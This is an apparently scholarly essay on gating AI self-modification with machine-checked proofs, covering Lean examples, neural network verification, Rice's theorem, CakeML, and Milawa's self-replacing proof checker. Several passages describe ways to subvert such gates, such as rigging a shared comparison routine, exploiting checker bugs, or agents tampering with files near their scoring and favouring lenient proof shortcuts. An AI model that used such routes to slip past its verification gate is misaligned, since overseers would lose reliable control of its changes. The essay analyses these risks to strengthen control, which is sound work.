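The starting version `v0` pays each request in full if enough money is left, and otherwise pays whatever remains. Its replacement `v1` never pays more than half of the remaining money. In each proof, the `show` line states the goal as it stands after Lean evaluates the program, and `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic on whole numbers, then proves it.

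The rejected version is `.request`, which grants every request in full. If it were safe, a request for 1 with nothing left would imply 1 ≤ 0. The gate can reject this version without the refutation, but the refutation shows that no valid proof of safety exists if Lean's logic is consistent.

Even a specification this small can contain mistakes. Suppose its author had written "the balance after a payment is never below zero", or 0 ≤ b − spend p b r. Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, and 3 − 5 is defined as 0, so this statement is true of every program, including `.request`. The gate would then have accepted every change, each with a valid proof.

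### Same, safe or better

Another weakness of `Safe` is that the version `.const 0`, which never pays anyone, satisfies it. Whether that matters depends on what the gate is for. A gate could require any of three theorems about a change, listed below from easiest to hardest to state. The order of proof difficulty can differ, since proving that two large programs always agree can be harder than proving that one of them is safe.

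The easiest to state is that the new version behaves exactly as the old one did:

∀ b r, spend new b r = spend old b r.

An equivalence proof needs no definition of safety, because the old version serves as the specification. Swapping the two parts of `v0` to get `.smaller .budget .request` passes this test. The new version then inherits every property of the old one's results, including those nobody wrote down. *Interaction Tree Semantics for RISC-V* uses such a theorem to show that a piece of compiler-level code and its RISC-V counterpart are equivalent. It also checks a reordering of instructions, which is harmless in some places but breaks code that calculates addresses from its own position. A gate that requires equivalence suits changes meant to save time or memory, but it would reject `v1` and preserve every mistake in the original.

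A gate that requires only a safety invariant allows behaviour to change within limits. It accepts `v1` and also `.const 0`. Ebner's theorem is of this kind. The great advantage is that the statement can cover all possible environments, so nobody has to estimate how likely each one is.

The most demanding theorem is that the new version is better according to a stated utility function. Suppose the budget is 100 and a minor request for 100 arrives, where each unit paid is worth 1. With probability p, an urgent request for 50 follows, where each unit is worth 10. The starting version `v0` spends everything on the minor request, for a utility of 100. The cautious `v1` pays 50 toward the minor request and, if the urgent request comes, half of the remaining 50 toward that. Its expected utility is 50 + 250p, so `v1` is better if p is above 0.2 and worse if p is below it. Neither program contains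 any information about p, so to prove that `v1` is an improvement, the gate needs a model of the environment that fixes or bounds p, and the result is only as reliable as that model.

The formalization also needs a model of running time. If the urgent request expires after 30 seconds, a version that takes a minute to calculate the ideal payment is worse than `v0`. The function `spend` returns only an amount. The designers could make it return a number of steps as well, but converting steps to seconds requires timing information for a particular chip, which instruction-set models such as those in Sail don't include. The Gödel machine needs hardware axioms partly for this reason.

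An early attempt at such a gate shows how much must be defined. In *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar and Fallenstein, 2017), an agent lives in Botworld, a grid-like simulated world where robots can inspect, build and reprogram one another. An untrusted program suggests a command, with a proof that it is no worse than a default command. A simple verifier checks the proof and runs the suggestion if the proof is valid, or the default if it is not. Each proof has to include definitions of Botworld and the utility function, which strained the software that handled them. Kumar and Fallenstein estimated that finishing a self-improving agent would take 4 person-years, on top of more than 25 already spent on the prerequisites. The estimate is a poor guide to labour today, because AI agents wrote nearly all of Ebner's engine and proofs in four weeks under one researcher's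 direction. But they worked from a published processor model, and no comparable model exists of the world in which a general AI system acts.

### What one can prove about a neural network

Most modern AI systems are not short programs like `v0`. Their behaviour depends on weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. Weights are still data, so a deep embedding works for them too. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give the usual form of the theorem. A network computes a function f from n input numbers to m output numbers, and the claim is that

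∀ x ∈ X, ψ(f(x)),

where X is a region of possible inputs and ψ is a condition on the outputs. If a network chose the payments, X could be all budgets and requests up to 1,000, and ψ could say that the payment is within the budget. For an image classifier, X usually contains one image and all slightly altered copies of it, and ψ requires the classification to stay the same.

The way to prove such a claim that takes the least computation is to pass intervals through the network, layer by layer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, let the first layer compute y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and let the output be z = y₁ + y₂. Both y₁ and y₂ lie between −2 and 2, so adding their intervals bounds z between −4 and 4. But z equals 2x₁, so it actually lies between −2 and 2. The interval calculation is sound, but it cannot prove that z stays below 3 because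 it doesn't account for y₁ and y₂ depending on the same inputs. A method called CROWN expresses the bounds as linear functions of the original inputs, and here it finds the exact range.

Real networks also contain non-linear steps, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. CROWN bounds each of these steps above and below with straight lines. If the resulting bounds are too loose, a verifier can split the problem into cases, for instance by handling positive and negative inputs to a particular ReLU separately. The number of cases may grow exponentially. Deciding such properties for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in the worst case.

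*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition that tests these methods, this time on networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. It also won the previous year with 2,575 problems settled, when the main track had 16 sets of problems instead of 24 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025).

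The success rate is impressive, but most of the questions are narrow. One set of problems concerns vision transformers, which are related to the networks behind today's language models but have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Each problem is to determine whether a network classifies one particular image the same way if every colour value changes by up to 1/255, and a proof for that image doesn't cover any others. Some small networks allow much broader claims, which are the useful kind for a gate. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions, have 300 neurons each and only five inputs, and the properties restrict their advice over whole ranges of flight conditions.

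Memory also limits the size of the networks that can be verified. Standard tools keep a network's weights and the matrices for its bounds on a single graphics processor, and one very wide layer can fill 4 gigabytes before the calculation begins. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways of dividing the work between two processors. Dividing both the weights and the bound matrices halved peak memory but made the bounds nearly useless in deeper networks. Dividing only the weights left the bounds unchanged and saved 34 to 39 percent of the memory on wide networks. Neither method saves enough memory to verify a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

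A gate also cannot simply take a verifier's word. In the 2026 competition, one leading tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner gave one. Ladner and colleagues name it as a longer-term goal to require proofs from tools that report a property as true. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, built a framework for checking such evidence in Lean. It defines networks as graphs of operations, and the intended theorem has the form

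checkCert(G, Φ, C) = true ⟹ Φ(⟦G⟧).

Here G is the network's graph, ⟦G⟧ is the function it computes, Φ is the property and C is a certificate from an outside tool. As in the proof gate, producing the evidence is separate from checking it, but here the evidence is about the network's weights. If the check succeeds, the property holds regardless of who produced the certificate.

So far the method works on small cases. On 30 robustness problems for networks that read handwritten digits, TorchLean's own bounds proved 6, and outside tools produced bounds sufficient for 13. The checks also relied on the computer's ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which Lean's kernel cannot reason about, so they were weaker than kernel-checked proofs. George and colleagues also define 32-bit arithmetic exactly inside Lean, but computing with it is slow. One stage of refining a small controller took about 0.015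 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds in Lean with the exact arithmetic.

Builders can sometimes avoid verifying the network. If a network proposes a payment and a line of ordinary code caps it at the money left, the budget is safe whatever the network's weights are. In the toy language, this is `.smaller net .budget`, where `net` is the network, and it has the same proof as `v0_safe`. Retraining the network would then need no new proof. This approach works whenever simple code can recognise a bad output and replace it with a harmless one.

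### Why "more helpful" has no formal statement

No simple code can recognise an unhelpful answer, and for language models even the region X is hard to choose. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a claim about every input is tractable only if some compact rule describes the set of inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of just ten tokens. A verifier that could only query the model would have to try all of them in the worst case. A verifier that reads the weights avoids this bound, but it still needs a meaningful region, and nobody has defined "all polite requests for medical advice" in Lean.

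The condition ψ is harder to specify. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) observes that formal methods require a precise mathematical definition of correctness, and that if we had one, we would probably not need a neural network. Engineers train networks to recognise cats or write useful replies because nobody can write down rules for these tasks.

One could define "more helpful" using a program J that scores each reply. The theorem would be that the new version has a higher average score over some distribution of requests. This is a valid formal statement, but J would itself be a neural network trained on people's opinions, and a new version could earn higher scores by exploiting J's errors. "Aligned" has the same problem, made worse by disagreement about which values J should contain. Kumar and Fallenstein wrote in 2017 that proofs about AI systems were premature because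 their specifications were still unclear, which remains true for "more helpful" and "aligned". More limited properties are much easier to state, such as that a system never spends more than its budget, never writes to certain files, or never changes itself except through the gate.

### The objection from Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, may make even a clear specification seem useless. It concerns properties of what a program computes, rather than of its source text. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

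No algorithm can tell, for every budget controller written in a full programming language, whether it ever overspends. For any program M, we could build a controller that runs M and, if M finishes, spends one unit more than its budget. This controller overspends exactly if M finishes. If an algorithm could identify every controller that overspends, it could therefore also determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) makes the corresponding argument for AI models. It assumes we already have a program that judges whether each output is aligned, and concludes that no verifier can decide for every model whether all its outputs pass.

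Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends the objection to systems that modify themselves. A fixed rule Φ turns each program x into its successor Φ(x). The central theorem is that, for certain rules, no algorithm can decide for every x whether Φ(x) has the same safety status as x. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even when we know the present version is safe, no algorithm can determine whether the next one will be, and that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

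The theorem is correct, but this conclusion does not follow from it, as the paper's own example shows. In that example, a program counts as safe if it returns an answer for every input, and Φ removes every answer except the one for input 0. Every safe program then has an unsafe successor, so anyone who knows that the present version is safe also knows that the next is not. The only hard part is deciding whether the present version is safe, which is Rice's original problem.

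We can still draw the weaker conclusion that, for some modification rules, no algorithm can predict in every case whether the new controller will be safe. Suppose a controller stores the text of a program M without running it, and a rule turns it into a controller that runs M and then overspends. The old controller is safe, but the new one is safe only if M never finishes, and no algorithm can decide that for every M.

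Gumbau Mezquita also considers having a second AI system check the first, a third check the second, and so on. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor too simple to represent everything the system below it might do would miss some violations, so each supervisor must itself be a general, self-modifying system. The same undecidability then recurs at every level, and nothing checks the system at the top. This is a reasonable warning about chains of AI supervisors, but it assumes that a supervisor must work out for itself whether the system below is safe. A proof checker does not have to, because the proposer supplies the proof. The checker can therefore be small, fixed and far less capable than the system whose proofs it checks.

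The paper also claims that any verifier that finishes in finite time can inspect only a limited part of a system's behaviour, and so must miss violations elsewhere. `v0_safe` is a counterexample. It covers infinitely many budgets and requests, yet Lean checks it in a moment because the proof is based on the program's text, not on a sample of its outputs.

A proof gate therefore only has to check whether a given proof is valid, which an algorithm can always do, and can avoid the question that Rice's theorem makes undecidable. It refuses every change that lacks a valid proof, whether the change is dangerous or safe. Rice's theorem rules out a gate that accepts every safe change and no unsafe one, but a proof gate doesn't accept every safe change. Gumbau Mezquita concedes much of this, saying that the paper's theorem need not apply if the designers restrict the permitted changes, and that demanding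 proofs keeps checking fast but means refusing some legitimate actions.

The size of that loss depends on how people or AI systems write the candidates. In the toy language `Prog`, which has no loops, an algorithm can decide `Safe` for every version because all programs reduce to linear arithmetic on whole numbers. A full programming language has no such guarantee, but a proposer can write programs with their proofs in mind and rewrite candidates that the gate refuses. For example, a controller that runs an arbitrary program M and pays whatever amount M returns may be impossible to prove safe. If the proposer adds one line that caps the payment at the money left, the proof becomes trivial. If M never finishes, the controller pays nothing, which is also within the budget.

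## Chains of verified versions under a fixed proof checker

The budget controller could not modify its gate, because `Prog` has no construct that rewrites anything. In an ordinary program, each new version usually replaces the gate along with other code. The simplest way to prevent this is to keep the gate fixed and let everything else change.

### The fixed-gate rule

Before their work on Botworld, Fallenstein and Kumar, in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, described such a rule for an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. The system installs an update only if it meets two conditions:

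1. The proof checker accepts a proof that the update behaves safely until it invokes replacement in its turn.
2. The update contains the same replacement mechanism, proof checker included, or no replacement mechanism at all.

Comparing two texts is enough to check the second condition, without a proof. The proof for the first condition extends only to the next replacement, so it does not have to cover versions nobody has written yet.

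Let S(v) mean that version v behaves safely until it invokes replacement, and let G be the text of the original replacement mechanism. The builders prove S(v₀) and put G into v₀. If vₙ contains G, then anything vₙ installs has passed through G, so S(vₙ₊₁) holds and vₙ₊₁ also contains G. By induction, every version behaves safely until it invokes replacement, and every replacement is checked. If an update drops the mechanism, the chain ends with that version, which then runs permanently.

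We concluded that S(vₙ₊₁) is true because G accepted a proof of it. That conclusion also requires that the checker accept only valid proofs, and it requires a reflection principle for the logic, which says that whatever is provable is true. No consistent logic of ordinary strength can prove this principle for itself. Fallenstein and Kumar obtained it in the proof assistant HOL4 by assuming that an extremely large infinite set exists, which standard set theory cannot prove. Under the fixed-gate rule, the builders make this assumption only once, because every version uses the same checker and the same logic.

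The rule also simplifies auditing. Each proof concerns only one version, so an auditor who finds v₅₀₀ running can check its proof and its copy of G without checking its ancestors. With the controller's gate, which required only `Safe old → Safe new`, the auditor would have to check the whole chain.

But the same text can behave differently in different surroundings. Suppose G compares texts by calling a routine in a shared library, and an update changes that routine so that every comparison succeeds. The update may well be safe until the next replacement, and its copy of G is intact, but every later update will pass the second condition, even if it changes G. The comparison therefore has to cover all the code that G runs. S also has to forbid the rest of the system from overwriting G in memory. If G is stored as source code, an update that includes a faulty compiler could also break G without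 changing its text.

### Compilers that compile themselves

Compilers translate source code into instructions a processor runs, and for decades programmers have used existing compilers to build the next versions of those compilers. A compiler is verified if there is a proof that, for every source program it translates, the machine code behaves as the source program should. In *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, Adam Chlipala (2026) points out that a compiler is also a program with inputs and outputs, so this theorem applies to the compiler's own source.

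Call a machine-code compiler M correct if, for every source program P, the output M(P) behaves as P should. Let K be the source code of a compiler, and suppose its developers have proved that K describes a correct compiler. Starting from a correct machine-code compiler M₀, they compile K repeatedly:

M₁ = M₀(K), M₂ = M₁(K), M₃ = M₂(K), and so on.

Since M₀ is correct, M₁ behaves as K describes. K describes a correct compiler, so M₁ is correct too. The same reasoning applies to M₂ and, by induction, to every Mₙ, so one proof about K covers all the rounds. If an engineer or an AI system edits K between rounds, the new source needs its own proof of correctness, but the induction stays the same.

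With an ordinary deterministic compiler, repetition soon stops helping. M₁ and M₂ both do what K describes, so they produce the same code for K, and M₃ is identical to M₂. Further rounds can improve the code only if the output depends on how much computation the compiler completes. For example, a compiler that spends an hour searching for fast code will examine more candidates once it runs faster.

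In 2014, Kumar, Myreen and colleagues reported in *CakeML* what they believed was the first verified compiler to compile itself. CakeML is a programming language based on Standard ML, and its developers did all the proofs in HOL4.

1. They wrote the compiler as a mathematical function in HOL4's logic and proved it correct.
2. A tool translated this function into CakeML source code and proved that the source code computes the function.
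3. They ran the compiler on that source code inside the logic, where HOL4 derives the result of the calculation by inference. The outcome was a theorem stating exactly which low-level instructions the compiler produces from its own source.
4. They applied the correctness theorem to that result, which showed that the instructions implement the compiler.
5. A verified translation turned the instructions into machine code for x86-64 processors.

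No unverified compiler handles the code at any stage, although a 30-line C program still has to allocate memory and start the result.

The final theorem allows the machine code to stop with output that CakeML's semantics permits, run forever after printing permitted output, or stop with an out-of-memory error. A program that only reported a lack of memory would also satisfy the theorem, so only running the compiler shows that it is useful. Kumar and colleagues ran four small benchmarks, and CakeML's code was faster than interpreted OCaml, a related language, on only one of them.

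The compiler has since become much more realistic. Tan, Myreen and colleagues (2019), in *The Verified CakeML Compiler Backend*, describe a second version that had many more optimisations and produced code for five processor families. The CakeML project now lists six. Tan and colleagues say that verifying a compiler not designed for verification is possible in theory but would take a prohibitive amount of work. The same presumably applies to putting an AI system behind a proof gate after it has been built.

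CompCert, the best-known verified compiler, cannot compile itself. Its theorem covers programs written in C, but its developers wrote CompCert in Rocq's functional language. Another compiler has to translate it, and CompCert's theorem does not cover that compiler. Chlipala reports the same obstacle with Fiat Cryptography, whose compiler accepts a part of Rocq's language too small to express the compiler itself.

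CakeML's published theorem covers only one round of self-compilation. On the developers' mailing list, Tan (2017), in *Iterated bootstrap theorem*, asked about a theorem for k rounds, one inside the logic and the others on an actual machine. Tan thought it could probably be proved with the existing tools, but that it would need awkward nested assumptions about each run. One of these is likely to be that the machine did not run out of memory. The paper induction above leaves such assumptions implicit in the phrase "behaves as". Myreen (2017), in a reply to *Iterated bootstrap theorem*, saw a practical use for multiple rounds. Running a large compiler inside a logic is slow, so a simple verified compiler could do the round inside the logic and produce a program that then runs the full optimising compiler outside it.

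CakeML also did not compile its own proof checker, HOL4. HOL4 is an ML program, but *Metamath Zero* (2019) observes that CakeML's version of ML was not sufficient for it. As a model for self-modification, then, CakeML is a compiler that can rebuild itself while its proof checker stays fixed.

### Chlipala's challenge

CakeML's self-compilation uses little search or parallel computing, whereas engineers who tune the software behind AI systems rely on both. Chlipala therefore proposes a harder test, in which a verified compiler compiles itself and uses computation on the scale of deep learning to search among alternative programs. The compiler should also meet any other requirements that turn out to matter besides correct output. Chlipala considers this good practice for controlling self-improving AI because compilers already exist, have a clear definition of correctness, and matter economically,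 since better compiled code reduces the number of data centres needed.

Nondeterminism, a difficulty known from computer security, can allow a system to satisfy its theorem and still do harm. A source program has many correct translations, and the specification has to permit all of them or it would rule out new optimisations. But a compiler that serves many customers could leak secrets by letting one customer's confidential code influence which translation another customer receives, even though every translation would be correct.

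The other difficulty is side channels, such as running time. An email server may give an employee the same answer whatever is in the boss's inbox, yet take longer when the inbox is full. Measuring only the total time can miss a leak, because a spy on the same cloud machine might observe when the server writes to memory.

Chlipala's remedy is for the designers to define a menu of fully determined behaviours, each acceptable, from which the system chooses exactly one without consulting secrets. The system can then surprise its owners only once, by which behaviour it chooses. This pattern is sensible for compilers, where a proof can show that every item on the menu preserves the program's meaning. For an AI system, writing the menu is as hard as writing the specification. Chlipala's own example, a menu of factory designs that all respect human rights, assumes that someone has already defined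 human rights formally.

AI agents have recently built verified compilers, so a reader's comment on Chlipala's post now looks too pessimistic about verified compilers in general. The comment pointed to a verified-compiler exercise from the research organisation Basis, which covered a smaller part of the problem, and suggested that even this part seemed beyond current models. By May 2026, Rinard (2026) had presented Axon, a compiler with machine-checked proofs that the code it generates is correct. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote all of the code and all of the proofs in Lean. Two months earlier, de Moura (2026) reported in *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* that ten agents had built a small language with five verified optimisations in one weekend. They wrote about 7,400 lines of Lean with 52 complete theorems, and de Moura wrote none of it. That language is embedded in Lean and its compiler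 is a Lean program, so, like CompCert, it cannot compile itself.

### Prototypes from 2026

Some researchers have started from self-modification rather than compilers. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026), an invited paper at the logic conference LICS, argues that programs that rewrite their own interpreters became notorious only because nobody could check the rewrites. Proof checkers can now check them, and language models can propose rewrites along with their proofs.

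Amin's main example is a tower of interpreters. Level 0 runs the user's program, level 1 holds the interpreter for level 0 as editable data, level 2 holds the interpreter for level 1, and so on. Normally, (+ 1 2) evaluates to 3, while (2 3 4) is an error because 2 is not a function. A program can propose a new rule under which (2 3 4) means 2 × 3 × 4, or 24. The gate admits only conservative extensions, which are changes that preserve the result of every previously successful call. The multiplication rule qualifies, but a rule that doubles every numeric result does not, because (+ 1 2) would become 6.

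Amin's *lean-emerald* rebuilds this tower in about 3,600 lines of Lean. Amin proved that the multiplication rule is a conservative extension and that, whatever changes the gate admits, a program without side effects that succeeded under the original interpreter still returns the same value. The refusal of the doubling rule is not proved but is covered by one of 23 runtime tests. At run time, this version's gate only checks whether a proposed change is on a list of approved changes, whose proofs Lean checked when it compiled the program. An AI system that invented changes while running would have to call the proof checker at that point, which this prototype does not do.

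A related prototype, Amin's *lean-grey*, also lets programs replace the policies that decide which changes the tower accepts. Its main theorem states that if all available policies are sound, the tower remains a conservative extension of the original at every level. Amin also proved that this condition is necessary. Under a policy that accepts everything, a program can install a rule that makes basic operations return 0. The repository's demonstration of changing a policy replaces one that rejects everything with one that accepts everything, so the theorem does not cover that run, although the change it then installs is harmless. As far as Amin knows, nothing in the tower can establish from inside that all available policies are sound, but Amin has not yet proved this.

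These are one researcher's small demonstrations. Anyone can recheck the theorems, but an interpreter for toy arithmetic is poor evidence of how much effort a large system would take.

Li and colleagues ran a larger experiment with self-modifying proof agents, but its guarantee is weaker because the fixed runtime checks the agents' mathematical proofs and not their changes to themselves. Because the agents rewrote code right next to the scoring, the runtime ignored their reports of success, ran them in separate processes on a copy of their files, restored or rejected protected files that they had altered, and rejected proofs containing Lean's placeholders for missing steps. Part of the gain on miniF2F, a benchmark of competition mathematics, came from practice problems that grew harder as the agents improved. The best agent solved 45.1 percent of the held-out problems with this method and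 32.0 percent when the practice problems stayed the same. Each figure comes from a single run, so the gap may be partly luck. A hand-designed system using a different language model has reached 99.2 percent.

Several of the later agents learned to try a tactic called `native_decide` early on. With this tactic, Lean runs compiled code and accepts the answer, so the proof relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. The runtime allowed the tactic, so the agents broke no rule. But selecting for solved problems favoured a shortcut that relies on more unverified software, and it will favour similar shortcuts wherever a fixed proof checker's rules are lenient.

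*Loom in Lean* (2026), a blog post from March, is the weakest kind of evidence. It proposed moving an AI assistant piece by piece from TypeScript into Lean, beginning with its memory. Code that stored a fact about the world without an expiry rule would fail to compile. None of the Lean core existed, and a day later the blogger installed an ordinary memory product and abandoned the Lean version of the memory. The proposal is still useful for its list of expected failures. For example, an AI model might write a memory search that satisfies every invariant but always returns nothing, or another program might bypass the checked code by writing directly to the database.

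### Changes that a fixed gate cannot accept

A gate can accept only changes that its definitions can describe. The processor model in the 2014 CakeML proof covered a small part of the x86-64 instruction set. Such models usually define no effect for an instruction they omit, so a successor that used one would count as faulty even if it worked correctly on the real chip. CakeML's developers extended their compiler to other processors by supplying formal models of them. A system behind a fixed gate cannot add such a model itself, because the model is part of the statement to be proved. For the same reason, a sequential system could not get approval to spread its work over a thousand processors if its builders had defined only what one processor does.

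Letting the proposer add the missing definitions would defeat the purpose, since it could define a dangerous instruction as harmless. Even careful people get such definitions wrong. *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research*, by the investment firm Paradigm, describes a formal semantics for Solidity, a language for blockchain programs. Solidity has no official formal definition to check this semantics against, and Paradigm expects that many differences from the language's real behaviour remain undetected. The firm has set up a public challenge to find them.

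The rule also forbids any improvement to the checker, but most of the work of proving happens outside it. The language model, the search method, the tactics and the library of lemmas can all change freely, as the tools of Li and colleagues' agents did while Lean stayed the same. Eventually, though, the checker becomes the bottleneck. If checking takes a tenth of the time needed for each change, no improvement to the rest of the system can make the cycle more than ten times faster.

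Bugs in the checker are a worse problem than its speed. If the checker has a flaw that lets it accept a proof of a false statement, every later version can exploit the flaw and none can repair it, because a repaired checker would fail the text comparison. People outside the system would have to install a new gate by hand and begin a new chain with the current version as v₀. They should also recheck that version's proof with the repaired checker, since the old checker may have accepted it because of the flaw.

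## Replacing the proof checker itself

Successive versions of a system can replace their proof checker if the old checker verifies a proof about the new one before the switch. Milawa, Jared Davis's theorem prover, does this ten times as it starts up. The first checker accepts only the most primitive steps of logic, while the last accepts whole sequences of proof tactics as a single step. Every checker after the first needs a machine-checked proof, but Davis argued in *A self-verifying theorem prover* (2009) that the first one is simple enough for ordinary human review to establish its soundness.

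### The switch command and the fidelity claim

Milawa's kernel consists of 1,700 lines of Lisp, a programming language that builds its data structures from pairs called conses. The first 800 lines define the original checker, `logic.proofp`. It treats a proof as a tree of steps, each with a rule, a conclusion and the subproofs that the rule needs, and checks that every step obeys its rule. The rest of the kernel is mainly a loop that handles four commands:

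- `verify` checks a proof and adds its conclusion to the list of theorems.
- `def` defines a function, with a proof that it always terminates.
- `witness` defines a function that picks an object with a given property, if one exists.
- `switch` replaces the proof checker.

After the command `(switch new-proofp)`, the kernel uses the function `new-proofp` to check all further proofs. It accepts the command only if the user has already proved a formula about `new-proofp`, which Davis and Myreen call the fidelity claim. Let C₁ be the original checker, N the proposed one, and E the axioms, earlier theorems and known functions that a proof may use. The claim is roughly that, for all x and E,

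N(x, E) ⟹ ∃p [ C₁(p, E) ∧ conclusion(p) = conclusion(x) ].

In words, whenever N accepts x as a proof of some formula, there is a fully detailed proof p of the same formula that C₁ would accept. Nobody has to write p down, and it may be too long for any computer to store.

Call the successive checkers C₁, C₂ and so on. The fidelity claim for a new checker is always that it accepts only what C₁ can prove, even if Milawa stopped using C₁ several replacements ago. Suppose this is true of Cₙ. If Cₙ accepts a proof of the fidelity claim for Cₙ₊₁, then C₁ can prove that claim too. If everything C₁ can prove is true, then the claim is true, so Cₙ₊₁ also accepts only what C₁ can prove. By induction, the same holds for every checker in the chain.

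This holds only if the logic of C₁ is sound, which Milawa never proves. Consistency would not be enough, as with the Gödel machine's axioms. Davis originally argued for soundness by pointing to the simplicity of the first checker, and a later proof in HOL4 made the case much stronger.

### From a definition in the logic to running code

The fidelity claim is about a mathematical function, but after a switch Milawa runs a program. If a user could prove the claim for `new-proofp` and then redefine the program of that name to accept everything, the theorem would still be true of the function, but the program Milawa runs would no longer match it. A fixed gate that calls a routine in a shared library has the same weakness.

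Milawa's kernel prevents this by adding the defining equation of each function a user defines to its axioms and passing the same definition to the Lisp runtime, the software that executes the program. The runtime treats any attempt to overwrite an existing definition as an error. Users also cannot redefine the kernel's own functions.

The logic and the runtime must also agree on what each operation does. Milawa's logic contains only natural numbers, symbols and pairs, so subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0, whereas Common Lisp gives −2. Running the kernel in Common Lisp takes about 300 extra lines of unverified code, partly to define operations that behave as the logic requires.

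Some functions in the logic have no working program. Milawa's formulas cannot contain "there exists", so the actual fidelity claim uses a witness function, which returns a valid proof of a formula if there is one and an unspecified object otherwise. Its defining axiom gives no method for finding the proof, so the kernel gives the runtime a version that stops with an error message when called. This is harmless because the function only has to appear in the claim and never has to run.

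### Why Milawa needs ten replacements

Davis first tried to avoid the intermediate checkers. He planned to write a second version of each tactic that spells out every primitive step, and to use these versions to produce a single proof for C₁ that all the tactics are sound. The proof was far too large to construct.

The solution was to add a few kinds of step at a time. For example, Milawa has no primitive rule for turning "A or B" into "B or A", so a proof for C₁ needs two steps. The first introduces "not A or A", which is always available. The second applies the cut rule, which derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C". Taking C to be A gives "B or A". The Level 2 checker accepts the reversal as a single step, along with 25 other rules of this sort, one of which replaces eight primitive steps.

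To justify the reversal rule, Davis wrote a function, called a builder, that takes a proof of "A or B" and writes out the primitive proof of "B or A". Three theorems about the builder are enough: its output is a well-formed proof, the proof has the right conclusion, and C₁ accepts it. So whenever the Level 2 checker accepts a reversal, a primitive proof exists, and Milawa no longer has to run the builder to produce it. A builder for a complicated rule can call simpler builders, and the theorems about it follow from the theorems about them.

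The Level 2 fidelity proof still had to consist entirely of primitive steps, and early in the project Davis doubted that anyone could produce it in practice. The finished proof took 421 definitions and 4,188 theorems and filled 1.7 GB, although about 80 percent of the definitions and theorems were general groundwork rather than facts about the new rules. The proofs for all ten replacements contain 2,081 definitions and 13,563 theorems and take up 8.4 GB, of which this first replacement accounts for about a fifth.

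Davis and Myreen measured the effect of the levels by constructing a proof of the same theorem at each level. The theorem is that Milawa's evaluator, which reduces an expression such as "5 factorial" to 120, gives only answers that the logic can prove.

| Level | What it adds | Proof size (million conses) | Checking time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Primitive rules | Attempt failed | – |
| 2 | Basic propositional rules | 8,289 | 31,451 |
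| 3 | Rules about equality and basic functions | 4,310 | 5,323 |
| 4 | Groundwork, mostly for clauses (lists of alternatives joined by "or") | 1,117 | 2,816 |
| 5 | Recorded reasoning from assumptions | 1,049 | 3,120 |
| 6 | Core method for splitting a goal into cases | 426 | 2,737 |
| 7 | The complete case-splitting tactic | 222 | 1,874 |
| 8 | Rewriting with a record of the main steps | 171 | 1,430 |
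| 9 | Unconditional rewriting without a record | 129 | 440 |
| 10 | Conditional rewriting without a record | 58 | 457 |
| 11 | All remaining tactics | 27 | 163 |

The Level 1 attempt failed after using more than 25 GB of memory. Between Levels 2 and 11, the proof became about 300 times smaller and its checking time fell from nearly nine hours to less than three minutes, although Level 5 made checking slightly slower. Construction time fell by a larger factor, from 6,238 seconds to 8. These results are for a single theorem, and the gain at each level depends heavily on which tactics a proof uses.

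The higher levels save work on steps such as rewriting, which uses earlier theorems to replace expressions with equal ones. A slow version of the rewriter records its steps in enough detail for other functions to expand them into a primitive proof, while a fast version keeps no record. Davis proved that both always reach the same result, so from Level 9 the checker can accept a rewriting step by running the fast version.

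Choosing the levels was a compromise. New rules had to shorten later proofs considerably, but the current checker had to be able to handle their soundness proof. Davis built tools to find which tactics made proofs long and worked on those. A self-modifying system that wanted a much better checker would probably face the same compromise, and might have to install several intermediate checkers of little interest in themselves.

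Nobody had to trust the software that found these proofs. Davis sketched them in ACL2, an older prover with a similar logic, and then repeated them in Milawa's user interface, which is deliberately unsound and lets users skip proofs or add any axiom. According to the Milawa project page, the finished prover found the proofs for its own lower levels and wrote them out in a form the first checker could accept.

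### Verifying the kernel from outside

The fidelity claims make Level 11 as trustworthy as Level 1, but they do not show that Level 1 is sound, that the `switch` command works, or that the Lisp runtime executes the kernel correctly. Davis and Myreen proved those three properties in HOL4, down to the processor instructions.

The checkers run on Jitawa, a Lisp runtime with about 8,200 verified x86 instructions. Jitawa has to compile new functions while it runs, because each new checker arrives as source code. An earlier verified Lisp interpreter was far too slow and could not use enough memory. Jitawa still depends on about 200 lines of unverified C and 200 of unverified assembly language to allocate memory and start the verified code.

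The final theorem is that, for every possible input, Milawa running on Jitawa either stops with an error message or prints only theorems that are true under a formal definition of what Milawa's formulas mean. Since the input may contain any definitions and any number of `switch` commands, the theorem also covers checkers written after Davis and Myreen finished the proof. They proved it using an invariant of the kernel: the current checker always accepts only formulas that follow from the rules of the logic. This is the most valuable part of the result for self-modification, because one outside proof about the replacement mechanism covers every replacement it will ever allow.

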